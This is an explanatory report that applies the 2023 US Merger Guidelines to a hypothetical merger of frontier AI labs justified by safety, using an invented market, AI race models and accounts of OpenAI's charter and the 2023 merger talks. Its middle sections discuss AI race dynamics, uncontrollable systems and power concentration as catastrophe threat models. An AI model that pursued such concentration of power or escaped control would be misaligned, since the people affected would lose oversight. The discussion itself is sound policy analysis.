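# How the 2023 Merger Guidelines would assess a merger of frontier AI labs justified by safety

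## What the Guidelines are and which deals are being assessed

The 2023 Merger Guidelines explain how the United States government decides whether a merger may unlawfully reduce competition. The Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, issued them jointly on 18 December 2023. Both review mergers and are together called "the Agencies". The Guidelines apply across industries. The only industry-specific supplement on the web page of the DOJ's *2023 Merger Guidelines* (2023) concerns banking, so a merger of AI companies falls under the general text.

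Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models at or near the most capable level. If each lab fears that a rival will get ahead, each may cut the time or effort it spends on safety, a behaviour known as racing. Two labs could therefore propose to merge on the ground that one lab would race less than two, which would lower the risk of a catastrophe. The benefit they claim would come from ending the rivalry between them, which merger law treats as the harm to look for.

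### The invented market and the four deals

A fictional market makes the analysis concrete. The labs, the deals and all the numbers are invented, and they correspond to no real company.

Eleven labs sell access to frontier models in the United States. Lab A has 35% of sales, Lab B 30%, Lab C 20% and Lab D 8%, and seven small labs have 1% each. Lab E sells nothing. It has a team of researchers, models it has trained but never released, and a stated mission of making advanced AI safe.

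| Deal | What happens | Share of sales afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Lab A merges with Lab B, in order to slow the race | 65% |
| 2 | Lab C merges with Lab D | 28% |
| 3 | Lab A buys Lab E | 35% |
| 4 | Lab A hires Lab E's team and licenses its models, and Lab E continues as a company | 35% |

Deal 4 is a reverse acqui-hire, in which a large firm hires a startup's leaders and staff and licenses its technology without buying the company. Lab A ends up with much the same people and models as in Deal 3, but the parties could argue that merger law does not apply because Lab A acquires no company.

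The table is based on the assumption that "access to frontier models in the United States" is the relevant market, meaning the products and the area within which the effect on competition is judged. In a real case the government would have to prove that, and the definition of the market is often the most contested part of a merger trial.

### What Section 7 forbids

In the Guidelines, the Agencies apply existing law, mainly Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which bars an acquisition if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". The ban covers any line of commerce in any section of the country, so a merger that may have this effect in one market is unlawful even if it leaves every other market untouched.

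The words "may be" reduce what the government has to prove. The Department of Justice's *Merger Guidelines* quotes *California v. American Stores* (1990), in which the Supreme Court stressed that a plaintiff need only prove that a merger's effect may be to lessen competition substantially. The Agencies therefore look at all the evidence to assess how large the risk is, without trying to calculate the merger's effects with certainty. The risk must still be real. In its 2019 decision on AT&T's purchase of Time Warner, the federal appeals court in Washington spoke of a "reasonable probability" of harm.

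Congress chose this wording because it wanted Section 7 to stop threats to competition in their early stages, before a monopoly exists. Courts call this "incipiency". The same 2019 decision describes Section 7 as a way to halt incipient monopolies that the older Sherman Act, the general statute against monopolisation and restraints of trade, does not reach. The Agencies can therefore sue over a merger of frontier labs A and B on the prospect that the merged firm will raise prices or let its models stagnate, without waiting for either to happen.

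The Agencies define competition as a process of rivalry that gives businesses reason to lower prices, improve wages and working conditions, raise quality and resiliency, innovate and widen choice. This matters for a safety case because public safety is not on the list, although a lab could argue that a safer model is a better one, which makes safety part of quality. The Agencies added the definition to the final version to answer critics of the draft, who had objected that "harm to competition", without a measure of economic welfare, gives little help in deciding a concrete case. Under the 2010 guidelines, the Agencies mainly asked whether a merger would create or strengthen market power, roughly the ability to profit from weaker competition. *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024), a Congressional Research Service analysis written for members of Congress, interprets the 2023 text as shifting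 emphasis towards market structure, meaning the number and size of firms.

### How the Guidelines work

The document contains eleven numbered Guidelines, and they fall into two groups. Guidelines 1 to 6 are separate ways of finding that a merger raises a concern:

- **Guideline 1:** the merger significantly increases concentration in a market that is already highly concentrated, or becomes so. The Agencies then presume that it is illegal. They measure concentration with the HHI, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares.
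- **Guideline 2:** the merging firms compete substantially with each other, and the merger ends that competition.
- **Guideline 3:** the merger makes it easier for the remaining firms to coordinate instead of competing.
- **Guideline 4:** the merger removes a firm that might have entered a concentrated market, or one whose possible entry already keeps the others in check.
- **Guideline 5:** the merged firm could limit its rivals' access to something they need in order to compete.
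- **Guideline 6:** the merger entrenches or extends a position that is already dominant.

Deals 1 and 2 combine labs that already compete for sales, so a reviewer would start with Guidelines 1 to 3. Because Lab E has no sales, buying it or hiring its team doesn't change any market shares, and a reviewer who looked only at shares would see no problem in Deals 3 and 4. The concern about those deals has to come from Guideline 4 (Lab E might have become a competitor) or Guideline 6 (Lab A might be protecting its lead).

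Guidelines 7 to 11 explain how to apply the first six in particular settings and add no further grounds for concern. Under Guideline 7, the Agencies consider whether an industry is consolidating, which would be relevant if Deals 1 and 2 arrived in the same year. Guideline 8 lets them examine a series of acquisitions together, so Lab A could not count on each small purchase being assessed separately. Guideline 9 concerns platforms that serve several groups of users. Guideline 10 concerns mergers between competing buyers, including employers, and frontier labs compete to hire the same researchers. Guideline 11 covers partial ownership, for example if Lab A took a minority stake in Lab E.

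The Agencies may base a case on whichever single Guideline makes the risk easiest to show. The parties therefore gain little by showing that their deal is harmless under five of the first six Guidelines if it fails the remaining one.

Section 3 of the Guidelines covers the evidence the parties can offer in response, which the Agencies call rebuttal evidence. The parties can make three main arguments: that one of the firms is failing, that new competitors would enter quickly enough to undo the harm, or that the merger brings benefits. Benefits count only under strict conditions, including that they require the merger and do not come from the loss of competition itself. Section 4 describes the tools for defining markets, calculating shares and weighing evidence.

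A hospital sale in 2026 suggests how hard the Agencies press on rebuttal. Fairfield Medical Center in Ohio, which lost more than $37 million in 2025, agreed to sell itself to OhioHealth, a large local competitor. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), the FTC doubted that Fairfield had looked widely enough for a buyer and asked it to look again. Several bidders came forward, Fairfield dropped OhioHealth, and on 1 September 2026 Adena Health, which runs no hospital in the area, announced that it was the buyer. In a joint statement quoted in Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026), the FTC's chairman and its other commissioner warned that "financial distress is not a blank check". A struggling lab that wanted to sell itself to Lab A would also be asked which other buyers it had approached.

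### Who has to prove what

"Prima facie case" is the Agencies' term for evidence that is enough to infer a threat to competition. Merger lawyers usually describe what happens next using the three steps set out in *United States v. Baker Hughes*, a 1990 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington. The government first presents its prima facie case, typically with figures on market concentration. The burden of producing evidence then passes to the merging firms, who try to show that the figures give a misleading picture of the merger's likely effect. If they succeed, the burden of producing further evidence returns to the government. The burden of persuading the court stays with the government throughout.

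In *Baker Hughes* the court said that the stronger the government's opening case, the more evidence the firms need to rebut it. It also said that concentration figures alone do not settle the matter, and the government lost despite a steep rise in concentration.

In Deal 1 the government would open with the shares of 35% and 30%, and the labs would then have to produce the evidence about racing. The Agencies describe rebuttal evidence as showing that the merger does not *in fact* threaten to lessen competition substantially. Proof that a merged lab would spend longer on safety tests does not obviously show this. It may even support the government, since the labs would explain the extra time by saying they no longer have to race each other. To make a stronger case, the labs would have to present safety as something customers value and would get more of, or as a benefit that meets the conditions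 of Section 3.

The Agencies follow this same sequence internally when they decide whether to sue, settle or take no action. To stop a merger that the parties won't abandon, they have to persuade a judge.

### How much weight the Guidelines carry

The Guidelines do not bind courts. The Department of Justice describes them as a "non-binding statement" about how the Agencies deliberate. They create no rights for merging companies and do not limit the Agencies' discretion, and the Agencies may argue theories in court that are not in the Guidelines. Judges follow the statute and earlier decisions, but they can treat the Guidelines as persuasive, as they often did with earlier editions.

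The Guidelines survived a change of government, though many people expected otherwise. President Biden's appointees wrote them, and the FTC adopted them by a vote of 3 to 0 when it had only Democratic commissioners. Melissa Holyoak, a Republican who later joined the commission, had said she would consider undoing them. But on 18 February 2025, the new FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told his staff that the Guidelines would stay, and Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the DOJ's Antitrust Division, told his staff the same. Ferguson explained in his memo, quoted in JD Supra's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect*, that "we should prize stability and disfavor wholesale rescission". He left room for revision if experience called for it, as the law firm Vedder noted at the time.

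The Guidelines were still in force in December 2026, and practitioners writing that autumn, including in the account of the Fairfield sale, treated them as the current standard. The FTC also uses them for AI. Brown (2026), in *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*, reported in January that Michael Franchak, an FTC lawyer, had said the Guidelines help the agency make informed decisions about AI mergers because the field is so volatile.

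Courts have relied on them less than the Agencies might have hoped, and mainly for familiar points. Quillian and Nabili (2025), in *Considering Judicial Treatment Of The 2023 Merger Guidelines*, went through the written opinions up to October 2025. They name three suits by the Agencies in which the judge cited the 2023 text on market concentration:

- In the FTC's case against Tapestry, a federal court in New York called the text persuasive on that point.
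- In the case against Community Health Systems, both sides' experts found concentration above the thresholds of the 2010 and the 2023 guidelines alike. That opinion no longer stands.
- In the case against the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons, the judge also took up one of the newer theories, harm to workers. She found the theory compelling but the evidence too thin, and stopped the merger on the conventional ground of harm to shoppers.

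All three mergers would have been presumptively illegal under the 2010 thresholds too. In three other cases decided in 2024, the courts applied the 2010 guidelines because the parties had relied on them or had no chance to address the new ones. Quillian and Nabili explain the pattern by noting that the Agencies had brought no cases on the bolder theories, so judges had no chance to rule on them. Both work at or with a firm that defends mergers, and Quillian used to work at the FTC, but this explanation is hardly partisan.

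The FTC's next big win came in a case it filed in December 2025 to stop Henkel, which makes Loctite construction adhesives, from buying the rival brand Liquid Nails. According to its summary of the complaint, the FTC relied on both case law and the joint guidelines to argue that the resulting concentration was unlawful. Loctite and Liquid Nails were the top two brands, so this was again a merger of close competitors.

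This history helps the government much more with some of the invented deals than with others. Deal 1 resembles Henkel, and the government could win on case law alone, though the Guidelines also support its case. Its case against Deals 3 and 4 would depend on Guidelines 4 and 6, where the law is less settled. The Congressional Research Service points out that courts disagree on how probable a newcomer's entry has to be, that "dominance" has no established meaning in American antitrust law, and that there is little merger case law on small firms that might one day threaten a large one. The Supreme Court last decided a merger case on the merits in 1975, so it has offered no recent guidance.

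### From filing to court

The government usually learns of a merger through an HSR filing, the advance notice that the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires for larger acquisitions. The threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, according to an article by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The filing starts a 30-day waiting period. If the reviewing agency wants to know more, it issues a second request, a formal demand for documents, data and other information. This stops the waiting period until the parties have substantially complied, which typically adds months.

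The required contents of the filing have been unsettled. A federal judge in Texas set aside the longer form the FTC introduced in 2024, as Crowell & Moring's *Recent Developments in U.S. Merger Enforcement* explains, and companies went back to the old one. By March 2026 the Agencies were asking for comments on a possible replacement, according to Koenig's *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking* (2026).

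Since 23 July 2026 the DOJ has also offered a faster route through the second request. The parties first hand over a smaller set of priority material. The division's leadership should then meet them within 21 days and give its decision within another 14. In return, the parties promise not to close until 60 days after they certify compliance. If the DOJ sues, they also promise not to close until a court has issued an order that the losing side can appeal. The DOJ can still demand everything. The offer does not bind the FTC, which has published a rule listing the factors its staff may weigh when they modify a second request. A route built around one or two decisive questions would suit Deal 2 better than Deal 1, where the market, the shares and the theory of racing would be in dispute.

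A review can end with the agency allowing the deal, settling or suing. The DOJ allowed Paramount Skydance's $110 billion purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes one settlement in which the DOJ let the building-materials company CRH buy a competitor after CRH agreed to sell two asphalt plants. In another, the FTC barred the gunmaker Beretta from placing non-independent directors on the board of its rival Ruger. The Agencies state in a note that the Guidelines do not cover remedies, which include the terms of settlements.

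The FTC changed how it challenges mergers in 2026. The DOJ has always had to go to federal court, but the FTC used to run two proceedings, as WilmerHale's *The FTC's Henkel/A-Paint Challenge* (2026) recounts. It asked a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily stop the deal, and argued the merits before its own administrative court. The temporary order required less proof than a permanent one, which critics of the system disliked, according to Wiggin and Dana's *FTC Foregoes Administrative Proceeding Option*. In February 2026, FTC Chairman Ferguson committed the agency to bringing merger challenges only in federal court, Kowarski (2026) reported in *US FTC chairman commits to bringing deal challenges only in federal courts*. The Henkel suit was the first success of the new approach. After a seven-day trial, a judge in New York permanently blocked the $725 million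 deal on 14 August 2026, the FTC announced.

Lawyers disagree about how much this changes. Rahul Rao, a former deputy director of the FTC's competition bureau, told ION Analytics (*FTC dropping administrative route likely to lengthen litigation, reopen 'one agency' question*) that a case could now last several months or even a year, up from a few months. Hill Wellford, who represents merging companies, thought the difference in the standard of proof had already almost disappeared, because judges know that a preliminary injunction usually kills a deal. William Kovacic, a former FTC chairman, called abandoning the in-house court "a serious mistake". A later administration could bring it back, although the Supreme Court made that harder in June 2026 when it held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will. To block the invented labs' merger, either agency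 would now have to prove its full case before a federal judge. The market is so volatile that the labs' shares of 35% and 30% might be quite different by the time the judge ruled.

The outcome also depends on who is in charge, since the Guidelines leave so much to officials' judgment. In late 2026 it was unclear who that would be at the DOJ. Gail Slater, the head of the Antitrust Division, had left amid reported disputes with more senior officials. Assefi, who had signed the memo keeping the Guidelines, left at the end of June. Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward was running the division in the meantime, and when Skadden published its survey on 24 November, the Senate had not yet voted on Adam Candeub, the president's nominee.

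Federal approval would not rule out a lawsuit either, because state attorneys general can challenge mergers under the same federal statutes. After the DOJ closed its investigation of the Paramount deal in June 2026, twelve of them sued to block it. They settled in September for commitments that included a minimum of 30 cinema releases a year. Consumers had also sued. On 5 October, Justice Elena Kagan refused their request to halt the deal, which closed the next day, but their Clayton Act claims are still in court.

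## State the safety claim: would fewer labs race less?

Labs A and B would defend Deal 1 by arguing that competition keeps them from testing their models for as long as they would like before releasing them or training the next ones. Each knows the other is close, so a lab that paused for three months would mostly be giving its rival time to gain ground. A promise to slow down together would be hard to check, and the temptation to break it would be greatest when the models were most dangerous. If the labs merged, one board would set the pace. They would say this reduces the risk of an irreversible catastrophe that would harm everyone, including people who never bought anything from either lab, and that lowering its probability by even a few percentage points would be worth more than years of lower prices.

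The legal question of whether such a benefit can count in a merger's favour matters only if the claim is true. The labs claim that fewer labs race less, and that combining these two labs would lower the risk. The first, more general claim is easier to defend.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use a toy model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why racing is dangerous. A developer has a safety range, the highest level of capability it can handle safely, and a capability frontier, the level it has reached. It is safe as long as the range is above the frontier. Safety research raises the range, and general AI research raises the frontier. A developer shows "capability restraint" when it holds the frontier back until the range catches up. Competitive pressure weakens that restraint. It also shortens the time a developer spends at each level, so AI systems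 of that level have less time to help with the safety research needed for the next.

There is some reason to think rivalry speeds the labs up. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the boom in generative AI might not have come so quickly without intense competition between the two companies. That is a journalistic judgement about events that happened only once, so most of the argument about whether fewer labs would be safer rests on theoretical models.

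### The race model

The model people usually cite comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and they protect the world only if that team wins.

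A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The team gets 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it dislikes a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win by choosing a safety level just under *s* − Δ, for an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins and the second team's expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team does better by overtaking when *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to cut corners and win. If Δ/*e* is above 1, the leader is completely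 safe.

Suppose the invented labs have capabilities of 1.0 for Lab A, 0.9 for Lab B, 0.7 for Lab C and less for everyone else, with an enmity of 0.5. Lab A leads by 0.1, so its safety level is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. At that level, Lab B expects a payoff of 0.1 whether it holds back or overtakes. If Lab A raised its safety to 0.3, Lab B would expect 0.15 from holding back and nearly 0.2 from overtaking, so it would overtake.

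| Case | Leader | Closest rival | Lead | Leader's safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No merger | A, 1.0 | B, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Deal 1, merged lab stays at 1.0 | A+B, 1.0 | C, 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Deal 1, merged lab slips to 0.8 | A+B, 0.8 | C, 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| B merges with C and reaches 0.98 | A, 1.0 | B+C, 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Deal 2, merged lab reaches 0.8 | A, 1.0 | B, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
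| Deal 2, merged lab reaches 0.95 | A, 1.0 | C+D, 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

Deal 1 is the only merger here that helps, because it removes the leader's closest rival. It halves the chance of disaster, from 80% to 40%, provided that the merged lab keeps Lab A's capability. If the merger goes badly and researchers leave, so that the lab's capability falls to 0.8, the whole gain disappears. A merger of B and C would raise the chance of disaster to 96%, because it would give Lab A a closer rival. Deal 2 makes no difference unless the combined C and D overtake Lab B.

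Sales don't affect these calculations. Lab E sells nothing, but if its unreleased models put it at 0.95, Lab E, rather than Lab B, would hold Lab A's safety down to 0.1. Deal 1 would change nothing while Lab E remained. Deal 3, in which Lab A buys Lab E, would raise Lab A's safety to 0.2.

Lowering enmity can raise safety as much as lengthening the lead. If A and B stayed separate but halved their enmity to 0.25, Lab A's safety would double to 0.4, and at an enmity of one sixth it would reach the 0.6 that Deal 1 achieves. Armstrong and colleagues mention ways to lower enmity, including building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects.

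### The number of teams and what they know

In the general version of the model, each team draws its capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is small, a team that skimps on safety can beat a much more capable one, and when μ is near zero, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. If μ is large, capability determines who wins and the risk falls.

With μ at 1, enmity at 0.5 and all capabilities known, the formula gives an average chance of disaster of 61% with four teams, 53% with three and 42% with two. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to "encourage groups to merge", which is close to what Labs A and B would tell the Agencies. But the gain is much smaller in the invented market, which has eleven teams. The chance of disaster is 83% with eleven teams and 82% with ten. These figures are also averages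 over random draws, so a reviewer can't use them to decide whether a particular pair of labs should merge. The effect of a particular merger can be far from the average, as the case of B and C shows.

Fewer teams are generally safer, but there is an exception when each team knows only its own capability. In that case only the weaker teams take risks, and adding teams makes it less likely that a weak one will win. When μ is large, this effect is strong enough to make fewer teams more dangerous. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from three teams to two raises the chance of disaster from about 3% to nearly 5%.

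Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With three teams, μ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 33% in that case, against the 53% above when every team knows all the teams' capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close has more reason to cut corners. This is a small point against opening merger talks lightly, because if A and B studied each other's models and the deal then collapsed, they would still be racing and would know more about each other's capabilities.

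The racers lose too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, a 2021 paper on the same model, calculates a firm's expected payoff before it knows whether it will win. With three teams and the same numbers, each firm expects about 0.31 when capabilities are public. If the winner were always completely safe, each would expect 0.67. Labs A and B could therefore be sincere if their documents say they want to stop racing, but that wouldn't make the merger a good way to stop.

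The model simplifies a good deal. It assumes a single race in which the winner takes everything and all teams feel the same enmity toward one another. It also assumes that any team can be completely safe if it goes slowly enough, and that a team always knows how safe it is. The model does not include customers.

### What later models changed

*To regulate or not* (2019) turns the single contest into a race of many rounds, in which developers may skip safety procedures to go faster. In the basic version, only a developer that skips them bears the risk. According to the paper, the main results hold when the damage can spread to others.

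More recently, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players in a simplified race developed less safely when they fell behind. The opponent's behaviour and momentum from the first round also influenced how safely they developed. This is a problem for Deal 1, because in the race model Lab C gives up once it sees it can't profitably catch the merged lab. If lagging labs instead take more risks, the merger would leave Lab C far behind and developing recklessly. The evidence is thin, though. The central findings came from exploratory analysis that wasn't preregistered, and the races were short. Every treatment also included a rival, so the experiment didn't test what happens when one disappears.

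The most detailed treatment of the number of labs is *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University. It models labs that divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. In the model, labs go too fast for two reasons. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning the commercial prize. Also, a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake, but each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds. That share is a third with three equal labs and a half with two.

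In Gan's main case, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing power goes into research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. Making every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety, without slowing research, would cut that chance only to 53.6%.

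The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. If the whole period lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces that behaviour. The direction of the results is therefore more useful than their size.

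Gan partly supports the merging labs' claim that fewer labs would race less. Each lab races harder when there are more labs, as long as the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on how many there are. If each lab instead adds a fixed hazard, labs may put less into research as their number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose 2026 work Gan summarises, likewise find that when a fixed pool of resources is divided among more labs, more of it goes towards speed.

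But most of the benefit in this model comes from ending the contest. If the catastrophe probability at full speed is 75%, removing the contest first closes more than 90% of the gap between racing and a common rule. At 25% it closes 69%. These shares fall to 65% and 44% when averaged over the order in which the two forces are removed. Deal 1 would not end the contest, because Lab C would still be in it. Gan also finds that when one lab adopts the coordinated pace by itself, its rivals slow only part of the way. A merged A and B that wanted to be careful would therefore still face pressure to race, though less than before the merger. The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 doesn't help in the model either, since it sets no limit on speed.

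Fudenberg and Koh (2026), again in Gan's summary, study two firms that choose how fast to advance and find that hidden capabilities make a moderate pace harder to sustain. This seems to contradict the 2013 result about information, but the settings differ. In a single race, a team that knows about its rival can work out how much safety it must give up. Over a longer race, a lab that has agreed to hold back needs to see that its rival is doing the same. Which setting is closer to the labs' real situation matters a lot for Deal 1, because if restraint can survive when labs can observe each other, A and B may not need to merge.

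### Objections to having fewer labs

The obvious problem is that some labs would remain outside the merger. Suppose a Chinese lab, or a group that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download, has a capability of 0.95. In the race model, it holds Lab A's safety at 0.1 both before and after Deal 1. If the outsider is at 0.85, Deal 1 raises safety from 0.2 to only 0.3, compared with 0.6 if there were no outsider. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says the race that matters is presumably the one between the United States and China, and warns that it would discourage cooperation on safety and encourage secrecy. An American merger would not remove either country from that race. The parties would need evidence about how far behind the foreign and open-weight developers are.

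The fullest discussion of these trade-offs is *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024), a rough research note published through Forethought, a research organisation. It covers combining all Western development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) into one project, probably with heavy US government involvement, which is a bigger step than Deal 1. Hadshar and Davidson think this might reduce racing between Western developers but are unsure how it would affect the race with China. A faster American project might widen the lead so much that there was less to race for, or it might frighten China into speeding up. They say it's "very unclear" whether centralising would be good overall, but they tentatively guess that it would be bad because it would concentrate power.

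The concern about power is hard to separate from the safety benefit. In the race model, a long lead over the next lab makes Lab A careful, but it would also let a lab's owners impose their wishes on others. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers an extreme version, in which AI progress accelerates so sharply that the first project to build AGI gradually becomes a de facto world government. Deal 1 is much less drastic than a single national project, since C, D and the small labs would carry on. But the merged company would answer to its shareholders, while a government project would be under some public control.

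A single project could also fail in ways that several would not. In the race model, a lone team always chooses complete safety, but only because the model assumes that the team knows how to achieve it. A real lab with no close rival could be mistaken about its own methods, and fewer outsiders would have the AI models and expertise to notice. Hadshar and Davidson point out that one project could be easier to protect because it offers attackers fewer targets, though a thief who got in would find everything in one place.

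People who favour fewer projects reply that each extra project is another chance to build a system that nobody can control, and that a safe system finished three months earlier might not protect anyone from an uncontrollable one. This argument is good if the projects are about equally careful and the danger comes mainly from the number of attempts. It is weaker if the labs are trying different approaches, because one may then find a safe and commercially viable way of working, and the others lose their excuse for not copying it.

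Rivalry might even reward safety directly, because customers who care about how a lab behaves can punish it only if they have another lab to switch to. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) recounts an episode from early 2026 that both sides could cite. Anthropic refused to give the US government unrestricted military use of its AI. The government labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its models, and OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War. Some users then boycotted ChatGPT and moved to Anthropic's Claude. So the lab that held back lost a huge customer to its rival and won some smaller ones from it. The dispute was about military use, so it is only indirect evidence about catastrophic accidents. But a merged lab would have faced neither pressure, and the 2013 model includes neither. Gan's model also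 deliberately leaves out customers' choices, to isolate the incentive to go faster.

### OpenAI's promise and the 2023 merger talks

OpenAI once promised to do something very like Deal 1. Its 2018 charter said it was worried that the late stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In the invented market, this would be like Lab B dropping out and lending its skills to Lab A. Lab A's lead would increase at least as much as it does under Deal 1 if the merged lab stays at 1.0, and no company would have to buy another.

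The promise was never as firm as it sounds, because OpenAI kept the right to judge whether another project shared its values and how close that project was. OpenAI repeated the promise in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles*, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published on 26 April 2026, does not include it (Altman, 2026). Altman writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Desmarais concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside for a safer competitor. That may overstate the change, since the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but a lab relying on the promise today would be taking a risk.

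Two leading labs have also discussed a merger, very briefly. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI's Board Approached Anthropic About Merger*, reported that the directors then approached Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about combining the companies, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Amodei turned down both ideas, according to two people cited in NDTV's *OpenAI's Board Approached Rival AI CEO To Replace Sam Altman* (2023). The Information noted at the time that he had left OpenAI to start Anthropic because he thought OpenAI was commercialising its technology too quickly.

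Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, testified under oath on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* he recalls a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know which side had made contact first. On a call that weekend, Anthropic's leaders expressed excitement and described practical difficulties. Sutskever was "very unhappy about it", but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive. He said the talks ended "extremely briefly" afterwards because of obstacles Anthropic had raised, which he could not identify. He confirmed the discussions in court in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*.

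Helen Toner, another director, denied having arranged the call and disagreed that the other directors had supported a merger, in a post that the Marketing AI Institute quotes. At the trial, she called making Amodei chief executive "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*, a brief summary of reporting by The Verge.

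No one in these accounts says the purpose was to slow the race. The directors had just dismissed their chief executive and urgently needed another, and disagreements about safety may have made Amodei a natural choice. Labs A and B could cite the episode to show that a merger between close rivals is conceivable, but it would be weak evidence that merging would make either of them more careful. The talks collapsed within days, so the Agencies never had to assess the proposal.

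## Measure concentration and the rivalry that would end

The Agencies begin a merger review by working out which products compete with those of the merging firms, because Lab A's 35% and Lab B's 30% are meaningful only within a relevant market. Whether the deal would make the world safer does not matter at this step. The assumed market here is access to frontier models in the United States. The labs would dispute it early in the case, since a wider market would shrink their shares.

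### How the Agencies define a market

The Agencies can define a market from direct evidence that the merging firms compete substantially with each other, or that a firm already has market power. More often they rely on the hypothetical monopolist test and the practical indicators listed by the Supreme Court in Brown Shoe Co. v. United States (1962).

The Agencies use the hypothetical monopolist test to define a market. They imagine that one firm sells every product in a group and ask whether it would profit from a small but significant and lasting price rise, usually 5%, or from a comparable worsening of its terms. If it would, the group is a market, because too few customers would leave for products outside it. If it wouldn't, the Agencies add the next closest substitutes and try again.

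Suppose consumer AI assistants cost $20 a month and each subscriber costs the seller $14, mostly in computing, which leaves a profit of $6. A 5% increase raises the price to $21 and the profit to $7. The monopolist profits from the increase if it loses less than one seventh of its subscribers, or about 14%. If each subscriber cost only $5 to serve, the profit would rise from $15 to $16, and the break-even loss would be only about 6%. The Agencies would compare the break-even figure with evidence of how many subscribers would leave.

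Many people use assistants free of charge, so a 5% price increase is not a workable test for them. The Agencies can ask about worse terms instead, such as tighter limits on use or a later release of the next model. They would then ask whether a single owner of all frontier models would profit from releasing the next one six months late. Labs A and B would have trouble denying this, since their argument for merging is that a lab with less competition would take longer to release its models.

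The practical indicators come from *Brown Shoe v. United States* (1962). They include whether the industry treats a product as separate, and whether the product has its own characteristics, customers, prices or specialised sellers. In *The 2023 Merger Guidelines: Law, Fact, and Method* (2024), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp welcomes much of the final text but calls the Agencies' reliance on *Brown Shoe* excessive, partly because the Supreme Court has repudiated the decision. In *New DOJ-FTC Merger Guidelines*, Sandford and Wong-Ervin, a former FTC economist and a former FTC lawyer who have also worked with merging companies, object that the indicators can be impressionistic and therefore hard to rebut. They advise merging companies to respond by carefully measuring how customers switch.

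That advice is hard to follow when the products aren't on sale yet. In December 2023 a federal appeals court considered the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer-detection tests, when most competing tests were still in development. As Sandford and Wong-Ervin recount, the court held that the FTC did not have to run the hypothetical monopolist test, because there were "no prices from which to build a data set". The Agencies could make the same argument about models that labs have trained but not released.

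### Five candidate markets

Consumer assistants, the chat applications that individuals subscribe to, have distinct customers and fairly uniform monthly prices. The labs would argue that people can also use search engines, so the Agencies would look at what subscribers do when an assistant gets worse. If most switch to another assistant and few go back to searching, search engines stay outside the market.

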